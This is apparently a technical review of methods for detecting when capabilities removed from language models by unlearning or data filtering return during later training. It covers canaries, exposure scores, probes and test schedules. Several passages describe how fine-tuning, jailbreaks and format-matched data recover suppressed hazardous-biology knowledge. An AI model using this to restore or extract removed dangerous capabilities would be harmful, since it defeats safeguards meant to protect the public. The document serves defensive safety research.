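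Developers can also bring back a removed capability while repairing the damage that unlearning does. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that became worse at answering questions in general after its knowledge of a set of news articles was removed. When the model was fine-tuned on Magpie, a public collection of instructions and answers, its general test score recovered, but so did its knowledge of the articles, although the two datasets were unlikely to overlap.

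### Shared sentence form matters more than shared topic

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark from the same group as Hu and colleagues, compares relearning from text at three distances from the removed subject. For WMDP, the closest text covers the subjects of particular test questions, the middle text is college biology, and the furthest is "Lorem ipsum" filler. All three brought something back, but closer text brought back more. This seemed to support keeping new training data far from the removed subject.

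*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) disputes that ranking on two grounds. The three sets differ in size, so a single pass through each gives the model different amounts of training. Recovery also rises and falls during a run, so a test at the end can miss the peak. The experimenters repeated the comparison with the same number of training steps for each set, tested after every step, and took the highest score. Closer text then lost most of its advantage. For questions about Harry Potter, the filler restored about as much as passages about Harry himself.

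They then tested their own explanation, sentence form, on TOFU. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors and tested whether it could give each author's full name. One relearning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. To measure how alike two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they used

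$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other. Averaged over all pairs, the name questions about different authors scored 0.4513 for similarity to the target questions, and the other questions about the same authors 0.2349.

| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered, same authors but other questions | Names recovered, other authors but same question form |
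|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

Each step used 16 short question-and-answer pairs, so recovery reached 80% after at most 368 pairs. The later dip to 70% amounts to about one name, since there were only ten authors. A clean reference model recovered no names from either set at any point, so the names came from information that unlearning had left in the unlearned model. The same-author questions failed even though they contain the names being tested.

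The experimenters attribute the effect to stock phrasing. Many of the forgotten answers share phrases such as "The author's full name is", and unlearning mostly blocked those phrases. When the experimenters supplied the words that lead up to the name, the unlearned model gave the correct name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names restored the phrasing, and the forgotten names returned with it. Rewording the forget questions in many different ways before unlearning largely prevented this. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, no names came back.

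Two smaller tests went beyond invented facts. On ten Harry Potter questions, training on nonoverlapping trivia about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and other characters restored good answers. Training on passages about Harry Potter did little, even though they contained answers to five of the questions. For WMDP, the experimenters replaced the key terms in part of a review article about the enzyme ACE with nonsense ("Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif"). After about 24 training steps on this text, an unlearned Zephyr-7B answered questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. Training on nonsense questions in the same format as the test questions had a much weaker effect.

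That WMDP result is less clear-cut than the TOFU one because the nonsense passage kept the names ACE, sACE and tACE, so it shared some of the original's topic as well as its form, whereas the nonsense questions shared neither name nor subject with the original.

Sentence form also does not readily explain the return that Jin and colleagues measured. Their biology forget set consisted of scientific papers, and the later training used instructions and answers, which usually look quite different. Form seems to matter most when the forget set repeats a few templates. A developer with such a forget set could measure how closely new data resembles it before training, since a topic filter would miss risky examples that share only its form.

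### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models directly on hazardous-biology papers, a much harder test than training on unrelated instructions. They made two passes through the WMDP forget set, which came to 305 million tokens and as many as 10,000 steps, at ten times the peak learning rate that Jin and colleagues used. Two of the four runs changed every weight, and two used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors.

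The filtered models were still resistant at the end of this training, whereas earlier safeguards added to finished models have generally failed within several hundred steps. The Wikipedia fine-tuning used the same training settings but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so the difference in results came from the data.

The filtered models could also get the missing knowledge from their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when each question came after the relevant abstract, which contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the experimenters both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts. A checkpoint test that never supplies a source text would not measure this ability.

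The filtered models' scores could also rise without any gain in knowledge. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained them on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This training often raised their scores on the hazardous-biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false texts adapted the models to biological language and made them better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

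*DETER* (2026) gives a much less reassuring figure for filtering. At the largest scale tested, a model trained without medical text needed only 0.10 million tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A variant that was also trained against medical text during pretraining needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the amount it was pretrained on. Shilov and colleagues' filtered Wikipedia models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up on biology.

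These numbers are hard to compare because the models, data, learning rates and measures all differ. A model can predict medical prose better as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style, but to answer WMDP questions it has to learn particular facts. *DETER* probably measures an early stage of relearning, which a monitor based on prediction loss would detect long before a test of facts did.

### The longest gap between tests

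Widely spaced checkpoints leave it uncertain when a capability returned. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned filtered models on virus proteins and scored them every 500 steps (131 million tokens), so it could report only the two checkpoints between which a model reached a given level of performance. The same spacing would allow only one test between the start and end of Jin and colleagues' run.

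Suppose a developer raises an alarm when the score passes $T$ and wants to catch the model before it passes $L$. In the worst case, one test finds the score just below $T$. The next has to come before the score can climb from $T$ to $L$, so the gap $g$ must satisfy

$$g\le\frac{L-T}{r},$$

where $r$ is the steepest rate at which the score rises. Among the methods Jin and colleagues compare, the largest rise is gradient difference's 48.8 points on Gemma 4, an average of 0.195 points per million tokens. If the developer can tolerate five points between $T$ and $L$, the gap comes to about 26 million tokens, or 51 steps. The steepest part of a curve is at least as steep as its average, so the safe gap is probably shorter than that. Jin and colleagues' own last gap, from 100 to 250 million tokens, is nearly six times as long.

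Narrow fine-tuning requires much more frequent testing. In the TOFU experiment, recovery rose from 20% to 80% in 12 steps, an average of five percentage points per step. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred similar examples would need to test every few steps, at least early on. To save compute, the developer could then test less often, but only if the score stayed flat.

Tokens are a poor unit for setting the gaps, because the learning rate changes during a run. Luo and colleagues found that the time it takes for behaviour to change is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If returns follow the same rule, a better measure of progress is the sum of the learning rates so far,

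$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\eta_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$. Jin and colleagues raised the rate gradually over the first 10% of the run and then lowered it. By this measure, their test at 10 million tokens came after only 1.5% of the total, and the tests at 50 and 100 million came after about 29% and 62%. A flat score at the first of these would have meant very little. Equal gaps in $S_t$ would put more tests where the weights are moving fastest.

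A removed capability can return during training and then fade again, so the developer also needs to record the highest score from the whole run. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) averages scores from three points in each run, which is reasonable for comparing methods but can hide a brief return. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store facts as vectors, takes the worst score over all steps and learning rates. This suits monitoring better because a developer might release any of the saved checkpoints.

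Developers can leave longer gaps between checks of a filtered model when the training data contain nothing about the target subject. On mixed data, they need to count the relevant tokens separately. If one token in a thousand came from medical papers, the model would receive *DETER*'s 0.10 million tokens within the first 100 million of the run. The model may learn more slowly from this diluted text than in the experiment, but the whole recovery could still happen within a gap of 131 million tokens.

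## Behavioural tests and canaries

The simplest way to test a checkpoint is to ask it questions and score the answers. This kind of behavioural test needs no access to activations and no extra training, and it measures what a user could get from the model. The result depends heavily on the questions, their format and the scoring, so the developer has to settle these before the run begins. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

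### Choosing the questions

A score on the target capability is hard to interpret without scores on other subjects. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, sorted questions from existing benchmarks into three groups. The target group was the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The neighbouring group came from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security subjects, which a good removal would leave alone. The rest of MMLU served as a general control. For each group, they computed the accuracy lost relative to the original model:

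$$\delta=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{unlearned}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}.$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU reduced accuracy by 48% on target questions and 28% on neighbouring ones. Gradient ascent reduced it by 55% and 57%, and also badly damaged general answers. A short round of retraining restored 27 percentage points on the target questions after RMU but almost nothing after gradient ascent, because that model could no longer answer much of anything. A target score that stays flat is therefore reassuring only if the model still answers general questions well.

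If scores on all three groups rise together during later training, the model is probably recovering from general damage or getting better at the question format. If only the target group's scores rise, the most likely explanation is that the removed capability has returned. If only the target and neighbouring groups' scores rise, the cause is unclear because the removal harmed both. Subtracting the neighbouring gain from the target gain would not identify the cause. In Jin and colleagues' run with REX, it would have reduced the ten-point rise in hazardous biology to 4.5 points.

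Control scores can also fall. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model that could match 43 terms from a biology glossary to their identifier codes before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning on some of these terms and others, it began to get 24 of the 43 wrong. If ordinary training makes a model forget facts at that rate, a steady score on the target could hide a partial return of the removed capability.

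Some of the target questions should cover facts outside the forget set, because a removal may block only the wordings used in training. The questions should also be independent of one another. Deeb and Roger made a reduced version of WMDP because many of the original questions draw on the same information. If ten questions depend on one fact, the return of that fact changes the score by ten questions at once, so the test is noisier than its length suggests.

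### Asking in more than one format

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) examines a Llama-2 model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on text that replaced names and terms from the books with generic ones. The developers then asked the model to continue passages and had GPT-4 judge how much the continuations showed familiarity with the books. The model scored 77% lower than the original on this measure, but it did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions and almost as well on questions with two options.

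The familiarity measure gave higher scores for the words that fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid, so it exaggerated the forgetting. A monitor that uses the same format as the removal has the same weakness. Lynch and colleagues also found that the model had lost familiarity with English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, which suggests that questions about neighbouring topics should cover more than the most obvious subjects.

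Even within one format, how much a model reveals depends on how it is prompted and sampled. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tests four unlearning methods with reworded questions, multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), and higher sampling temperatures, which make word choice more random. For all four methods, rewording recovered the least (28% to 40%) and jailbreaks the most (38% to 54%). A checkpoint test that uses only plain questions will tend to underestimate what a determined user could extract.

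The same experiments show why refusals need to be counted separately. With one method, the model refused 38% of questions on the forgotten material, and with another it refused 19%. If a checkpoint stops refusing, its accuracy may rise because it attempts more questions, even though it has regained no knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they test recognition, and a model can often guess from the options. Free-text answers test recall but need a grader. Practical tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, come closest to the capability that worries developers, but their scores lag, so most of the knowledge could be back before they rise noticeably. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$, which is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 11% when $p$ is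 0.8 and 35% when $p$ is 0.9.

### Answer probability as an early warning

Accuracy has a similar blind spot, because it registers an answer only once that answer beats every alternative. The probability behind the answer can move much earlier. For a question $x$ and a right answer made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the log-probability is

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

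Suppose a developer asks 100 four-option questions, and after the removal the model picks option A every time. A is right for 25 of the questions, so accuracy is at chance. The probabilities in this invented table are averages over the other 75 questions.

| Checkpoint | Probability of the right option | Probability of A | Probability of each other wrong option | Accuracy on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
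| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 69% |

The probability of the correct option triples by checkpoint 4, while accuracy rises by two points. Accuracy then jumps by 42 points between checkpoints 4 and 5, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have had almost no warning.

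The model still answers all 75 questions wrongly at checkpoint 3, so the rise up to that point is not yet a capability. The right answer's probability could also rise without any knowledge returning. If the model merely lost its preference for A, every option would drift toward 0.25, and the right one would climb from 0.10 along with the other two wrong ones. Here those two stay at 0.10, so the model must have some information about which option is right. The useful comparison is therefore between the right answer and wrong answers of the same form.

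This matters even more for free text. Ataee and Triantafillou measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Unlearning with NPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by a factor of about $10^{31}$ on hazardous text, but by a factor of only 1.1 on general text. Later training could undo most of the increase on hazardous text just by making the model write normal sentences about biology again.

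In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a model's existing latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of which facts it learned during fine-tuning. For the biology glossary, it also best predicted which pairs of terms and codes the model began to get right without training on them. Nobody had removed that knowledge beforehand, so the result is evidence only by analogy that latent knowledge could give early warning of a removed capability's return.

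*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* compares two unlearned models. The model with the higher average loss on the forgotten answers (6.02 against 4.73) also needed more retraining to regain 90% of its original performance (820 steps against 290). Two models cannot establish a general rule, but this is the result one would expect if a lower answer probability means a more thorough removal. A rise in probability is therefore a reason to run the slower tests at once and save more checkpoints. How large the rise should be before taking these steps depends on the number of questions and the noise between checkpoints.

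### Exposure: ranking a secret among its alternatives

Privacy researchers had already developed a measure based on comparing a right answer with its alternatives. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to know whether language models memorise private details such as credit card numbers. They planted canaries, sentences containing a random secret, in the training data. After training, they ranked the true secret among all the secrets they could have planted, from the most to the least probable according to the model. The canary's exposure is

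$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible secrets.

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are $10^9$ nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. The trained model ranked the true number first, so its exposure was $29.9-\log_2 1=29.9$, the maximum. If the number had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been $29.9-10.0=19.9$. A number the model had never seen would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by someone guessing in the model's order.

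A model can rank a canary first and still not produce it. After the words "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2, so letting the model finish the sentence would have given the wrong number. In another experiment, a model whose training data included one invented social security number completed it correctly only when the prompt contained the first few digits.

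Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure from samples. If none of 1,000 random candidates is more probable than the true secret, the exposure is probably around 10 or higher, but the sample cannot show how much higher. To estimate higher exposures, they fitted a smooth curve to the candidates' log-probabilities and extrapolated.

Exposure can be measured during training as well as afterward. In one run, estimates taken after every small batch of text jumped each time the canary appeared and then declined until its next appearance. A canary's exposure at a checkpoint therefore depends partly on how recently the model trained on it.

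Exposure can also make ordinary knowledge questions more sensitive. A question with four options has a maximum exposure of only 2, while one that asks in which year of the twentieth century an event happened has 100 candidates and a maximum of 6.6. A developer could therefore see the right year rise from fiftieth place to fifth well before the model gave it as an answer.

### Canary strings in test files

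Some benchmark authors put a long random identifier, called a canary string, in every file of their test so that developers can find and delete the files before training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, has one. If a model can complete the string, or ranks it far above other random strings, its training data probably included the test files or copies of them.

A developer monitoring a removed capability could add a canary string to its own question files. If the questions leaked into the later training data, the model might memorise the answers, and the target score would rise without any wider return of the capability. High exposure for the string would point to that explanation.

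A low exposure for the canary string would not rule out that the model was trained on the test questions. Someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it. Standard data cleaning can also remove repeated text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that one common filter for exact duplicates deleted about half of the identical 100-token passages they had planted, although it missed random strings of ten characters.

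### Behavioral Canaries

Text canaries depend on memorisation, and reinforcement learning produces little of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system (often a second model, called a reward model) rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) designed a canary for this stage because they were concerned that an AI provider might train on customers' documents after promising not to.

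The design plants a habit in place of a secret. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and adds an instruction to begin the answer with an odd pattern, such as a fixed string of capital letters, whenever the marker is present. The auditor then gives slightly better feedback to answers that follow the pattern. If the provider trains on questions, answers and feedback alone, the model cannot connect the pattern with the marker, because it never sees the documents. If the provider includes the documents, the model may learn the connection. The audit measures

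$$s=\text{average of }\big[\log p(m\mid d_{\text{marked}},q)-\log p(m\mid d,q)\big],$$

where $m$ is the pattern, $q$ a question, and $d$ and $d_{\text{marked}}$ the same document without and with the marker.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 models on each of two datasets, half with the documents and half without, and put canaries in 1% of the examples. They set the alarm level so that the audit wrongly flagged no more than 10% of the models trained without documents. At that level, it caught 67% of the models trained on documents for question answering and 60% of those trained on meeting summaries. The 67% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%.

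A larger share of alarms is false when violations are rare. On the question-answering data, 87% of alarms would be correct if half of all providers broke their promise, but only 43% would be correct if one in ten did, assuming the same error rates.

The effect on each model was small. For question answering, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by about 0.08, making it roughly 8% more likely. The reward model had learned a preference about six times as strong, but most of it did not carry over to the final model. The signal was weaker with canaries in 0.5% of the examples, and close to zero at 0.1%. Random text planted in the documents did no better than chance, catching 10% of violations at a 10% false-positive rate.

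These results concern what entered the training data and do not measure whether a removed capability has returned. They do suggest that during reinforcement learning, a developer monitoring for a return should look for small shifts in how the model tends to answer, averaged over many prompts, because testing whether the model recites particular strings may detect nothing. The experiments used small models, with one to two billion weights, and assumed that the planted examples survived the provider's data cleaning.

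### What else changes a canary's reading

Even in supervised fine-tuning, where models do memorise, the same canary can give very different readings. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce answers that ended in a secret code. The input also contained the code in some runs and a placeholder in others. At test time, they left the code out of the input and computed the code's exposure.

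When the training input showed the code, the models hardly memorised it. GPT-OSS-20B, trained to sort banking queries, reached a median exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances of each code. When the input hid the code, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The models probably memorised visible codes less because they could predict them by copying, so training did little to make them link each code with the customer's name. When the experimenters put a different code in the input, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

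Some tests fell between these extremes, using inputs that contained the code in encoded form. In a model trained on screenshots, reversing the characters in blocks or shifting each one along the alphabet raised exposure only modestly. Doing both could raise median exposure to 8.76, compared with 14.29 for a hidden code. When information is present but hard to decode, the model still seems to be under some pressure to memorise it.

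Timing also mattered, and its effect depended on the learning rate. The table gives the median exposure of codes that GPT-OSS-20B was trained on eight times each.

| Learning rate | Codes in the first fifth of training | Codes in the middle fifth | Codes in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling toward zero | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

The model remembered recent codes best when the learning rate was constant, but when the rate fell, each training step barely changed the weights by the time the late codes appeared. This is another reason to track the sum of learning rates as well as the number of tokens.

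A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the data. Codes that GPT-OSS-20B saw four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared more often. A model trained on screenshots showed the same effect even when the experimenters kept the compared codes, their positions and their number of appearances fixed. The extra canaries may have trained the model to memorise codes in this format, though the study does not isolate the cause.

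Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, to vary the timing and the other canaries, and to report exposure separately from what the model generates. They also caution that results for tidy codes may not carry over to real records, which are messier. A developer who uses canaries to monitor a removed capability faces this problem to a greater degree, because the capability covers a whole subject.

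### Planting a topic, removing it and watching for its return

The canaries described so far show whether a model has learned something. To detect the return of a removed capability, a developer needs a canary that the model has learned, lost and might regain. One way to do this is to train the model on a harmless invented topic before the removal, remove that topic by the same method as the target capability, and test for it at every later checkpoint. If the topic came back, the developer would have reason to suspect that the removal of the target capability was failing too.

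An invented topic is convenient because the developer knows every fact in it, can write any number of questions, and never has to handle hazardous material. Cui and colleagues provide a recipe, although they developed it to prove ownership of data. They had a language model invent a dish called Heritage Pie, chose its attributes at random (it comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya), and generated varied documents about it. To test a model, they compared its loss on the true facts with its loss on 1,000 versions that had other attributes, such as France or turkey:

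$$z=\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{true}}-\text{mean loss}_{\text{false}}}{\text{standard deviation of loss}_{\text{false}}}.$$

A score below about −1.7 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Models with 160 million weights scored below this threshold when their 100 million tokens of training text included 256 or more documents about the dish. More text on other subjects weakened the effect. The planted facts survived continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary later training does not necessarily erase a stand-in.

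The score should be strongly negative before the removal. A score near zero means that the model treats the true facts like the false ones, as a model never trained on the topic would. A strongly positive score means that the model avoids the true facts in particular, which is a sign of suppression. The first sign of a return might then be a fall from a positive score toward zero. *SHRED* (2026) uses a privacy score with the same structure, in which zero matches a model trained without the forget set and positive values mean that unlearning has overshot. A second invented topic, planted in the same way but not removed, would show how much later training weakens such facts.

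Several published experiments support parts of this plan. *Hubble* (2025) planted passages and personal details in the pretraining data of models with up to 8 billion weights, and trained matching models without them. It then tried to remove the planted material with RMU and two other methods. All three moved the model closer to the one trained without the material, but none matched that model on the planted material while leaving everything else unchanged. Deeb and Roger also ran their retraining test on random birth years for made-up people. The TOFU experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* come closest to monitoring, since they tracked invented facts through planting, removal and return over successive training steps.

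None of these experiments compares the return of an invented topic with the return of a hazardous subject removed from the same model. The plan depends on a link between the two. Without it, a developer who saw the invented topic return would know that its removal had failed, but not how much of the hazardous capability had returned.

### Whether the stand-in would return before the target

The canary and the dangerous capability will probably behave differently after removal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals that are usually both called unlearning. Untraining undoes the effect of particular examples, called the forget set, while unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour, including everything the model could infer about it from examples outside that set. Removing knowledge of a dish that appears in a few hundred documents is close to untraining,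 but removing the ability to work with dangerous viruses is unlearning.

The same algorithm can have different effects in these cases. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of a model's loss to its individual weights. On TOFU's invented authors, most methods barely changed it. On WMDP, NPO changed it by 6% for hazardous text and by 12% for neighbouring text. On a set of books, NPO changed it by 13% for the target and only 0.03% for neighbouring text. A clean removal of the stand-in is therefore weak evidence that the target was removed as cleanly.

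If the developer planted the stand-in during a short fine-tuning stage, it would probably return later than the target, or not at all, because unlearning seems to hold up better on fine-tuned facts than on pretrained ones. Theory offers little help in predicting one from the other. Huang and colleagues extend their account of relapse to unlearning, but only for knowledge the model acquired in fine-tuning. Planting the topic throughout pretraining would make the comparison fairer, but the developer would have to plan the monitor before pretraining begins.

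A corpus for continued pretraining may also contain a good deal of biology, but it will contain nothing about Heritage Pie. The target could then return through new learning while the score on the stand-in stayed flat. At best, the stand-in can show that later training is undoing the removal. It is of little use to a developer who filtered the pretraining data, because there is no removal to undo.

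The stand-in is more likely to return early when its documents and questions repeat a few sentence patterns that also occur in the new data, as in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Varying the documents would reduce this risk. The stand-in may also seem to return early because its test is more sensitive than the target's. A developer can notice a slight improvement by checking how highly the model ranks the correct country of origin for Heritage Pie among many countries, but has no comparable list of wrong answers for the ability to plan an experiment. An early alarm would be useful if it came before most returns of the target, but not if it came just as often when the target stayed removed.

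A developer could avoid the problem with invented subjects by choosing a real but harmless one. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, targets for unlearning celebrities whom the model could already identify. A harmless subject scattered through thousands of pretraining documents would resemble a hazardous one more closely than a planted dish does. But it would have no clean reference, and the new training data might well mention it.

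The way to find out whether either kind of stand-in works is to run removal and later training many times on smaller models, with the target and the stand-in both present, and record the step at which each one returns. The lead time of a run is

$$\text{lead}=t_{\text{target}}-t_{\text{stand-in}}.$$

The runs should vary the removal method and the new data, because both affect the result. They should also include some in which the target does not return, to count false alarms. If the target returned in 20 runs and the stand-in gave a useful early warning in only 14, a developer relying on the stand-in alone would have detected the other six returns late or not at all.

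## Probes that read the removed concept from activations

A model can have knowledge that none of its answers reveal, so a behavioural test may be late to detect the return of a removed capability. A probe can be used to detect the knowledge in the activations the model computes as it processes a question, before it answers. If the removed concept reappeared in the activations at an earlier checkpoint than in the answers, the developer would have more time to respond. How well this works depends on how the removal changed the activations and on whether the developer fits a new probe at each checkpoint.

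### Fitting a probe and scoring checkpoints

The developer starts with examples whose labels have to depend on the removed knowledge. A probe that separates virology articles from cookery articles would succeed on almost any language model, because the two kinds of text use different words. Lynch and colleagues set a harder task for the model that was meant to have forgotten Harry Potter. They trained a probe at every layer to distinguish the right answer to a trivia question from a wrong one.

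The developer runs each example through the model and records the activation $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token, by which point the model has taken in the whole question. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, each example becomes a list of 4,096 numbers with a label $y$ of 1 or 0. Logistic regression then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

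is close to 1 for examples labelled 1 and close to 0 for the others. It does this by minimising

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where the last term discourages large weights. The language model itself does not change. The probe's score is the share of new examples that it classifies correctly. Some researchers report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random example labelled 1 above a random example labelled 0. On that scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

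The developer scores every later checkpoint on the same examples at the same layers. A score higher than the starting checkpoint's would suggest that the removed concept has returned.

### Controls

A linear probe given 4,096 activation values per example can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, including a random one, so only its score on new examples is informative. Shuffling the labels before fitting gives a baseline. If a probe fitted to shuffled labels still scores well above 50% on new examples, something is wrong with the test.

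Shuffling does not catch a probe that has learned a real but irrelevant difference. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether models still encode passages they have memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. They compared each passage with an unmemorised paraphrase. A probe trained on a single pair scored 100% on every model, because it only had to recognise the words. They therefore trained the probe on all the pairs but one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for each pair.

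The probe could also separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Its accuracy in the middle layers was about 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. Much of what looked like memorisation was therefore a difference in wording. Subtracting the accuracy on paraphrases left an average gap of 19 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Even a Pythia-70M network with random weights showed a gap of 19 points, compared with 32 after pretraining. The random network's gap was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the pretrained network's was largest in the middle layers.

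The best layer to probe is hard to predict. In four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, the gap peaked anywhere from 38% to 92% of the way through the network. A developer should therefore fit a probe at every layer. The highest of many scores will be high partly by chance, so the shuffled baseline must also use its highest score across layers.

A score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it, since reversing the probe's predictions would make it accurate. In one of Rupa and Andy's models, a newly fitted probe misclassified every held-out passage. An auditor who saw only the 0% accuracy might have concluded that the concept was completely erased. Rupa and Andy report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which makes even a useless probe look better than chance. With seven passages, a probe that guesses at random averages 66%. When they also took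 the best score from five layers, the 95th percentile for shuffled labels was 93%, so even a very high score can be meaningless when the test set is small.

Above all, a probe for a removed capability needs the clean reference as a control. The probe learns from its own training examples, so it can learn to recognise a concept that the model never learned if the model's general-purpose features are good enough.

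### When the probe has no room to rise

After suppression, a probe's score can start near its maximum. The knowledge could then return fully to the model's answers while the score hardly changed.

Lynch and colleagues found that, on easy questions, probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On harder questions, where the wrong answer was more plausible, probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model than on the original. Rupa and Andy found much the same in a tiny network that had memorised nine secrets. Editing the weights directly cut the probability the network gave the secrets from 0.978 to under 0.0001, but the probe still scored 100%. When they instead trained the network to imitate one that had never seen the secrets, the probe scored 92%, compared with 66% at the best layer of the imitated network.

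In other cases there is some room between the clean reference and the original model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied image classifiers, for which training a clean reference takes little compute. They used seven methods to make a network forget one of ten classes, aeroplanes, and then fitted a linear probe on images of all ten. The third column of the table gives each probe score on a scale where the clean reference is 0 and the original model is 1.

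| Network | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Place on the scale | Probe accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 1 | 98.1% |
| Clean reference | 45.1% | 0 | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 0.02 | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4% | 0.08 | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 0.17 | 23.9% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 0.47 | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 0.47 | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0.56 | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 0.72 | 98.1% |

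Almost all the unlearned networks had nearly stopped recognising aeroplanes in their own output; the exception was Boundary Shrink, at 14%. Probes on the clean reference scored 45%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, because features learned from other images also help to pick out aeroplanes. A developer who compared the probes only with chance would have concluded that even this network remembered the class. The last column shows that UNSIR ruined the network's features for everything, not just aeroplanes.

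The probe score could rise by 52 points for a monitor that started from the SCRUB network, and by 15 for one that started from POUR-P. But this margin did not predict how easily the class came back. When Yong and colleagues retrained four of the unlearned networks on five aeroplane images, SCRUB recovered the class first, within five epochs, although it lost the other nine classes. Amnesiac, which had a much higher probe score, did not recover it in the time allowed. SSD and POUR-D had identical probe scores, but SSD took 25 to 35 epochs to recover, while POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two of three runs where it recovered.

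RMU appears to create the opposite situation. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU-treated language models do not reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. They give no figures, but the early test of CUT, RMU's forerunner, gave the same result. This makes sense because RMU disrupts the activations but can leave most of the weights unchanged. Probe accuracy would then start low and might rise as soon as later training weakened the disruption. Low accuracy at the starting checkpoint would not show whether the knowledge was gone.

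Rupa and Andy's own RMU result seems to contradict this, since their probe still scored 86% on an RMU-treated Pythia-70M, compared with 93% before unlearning. But RMU had barely reduced how much that model recited the memorised passages, so the result shows little about how the probe would perform after effective removal. The test set was also tiny. The scores are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that a single example separates 86% from 93%.

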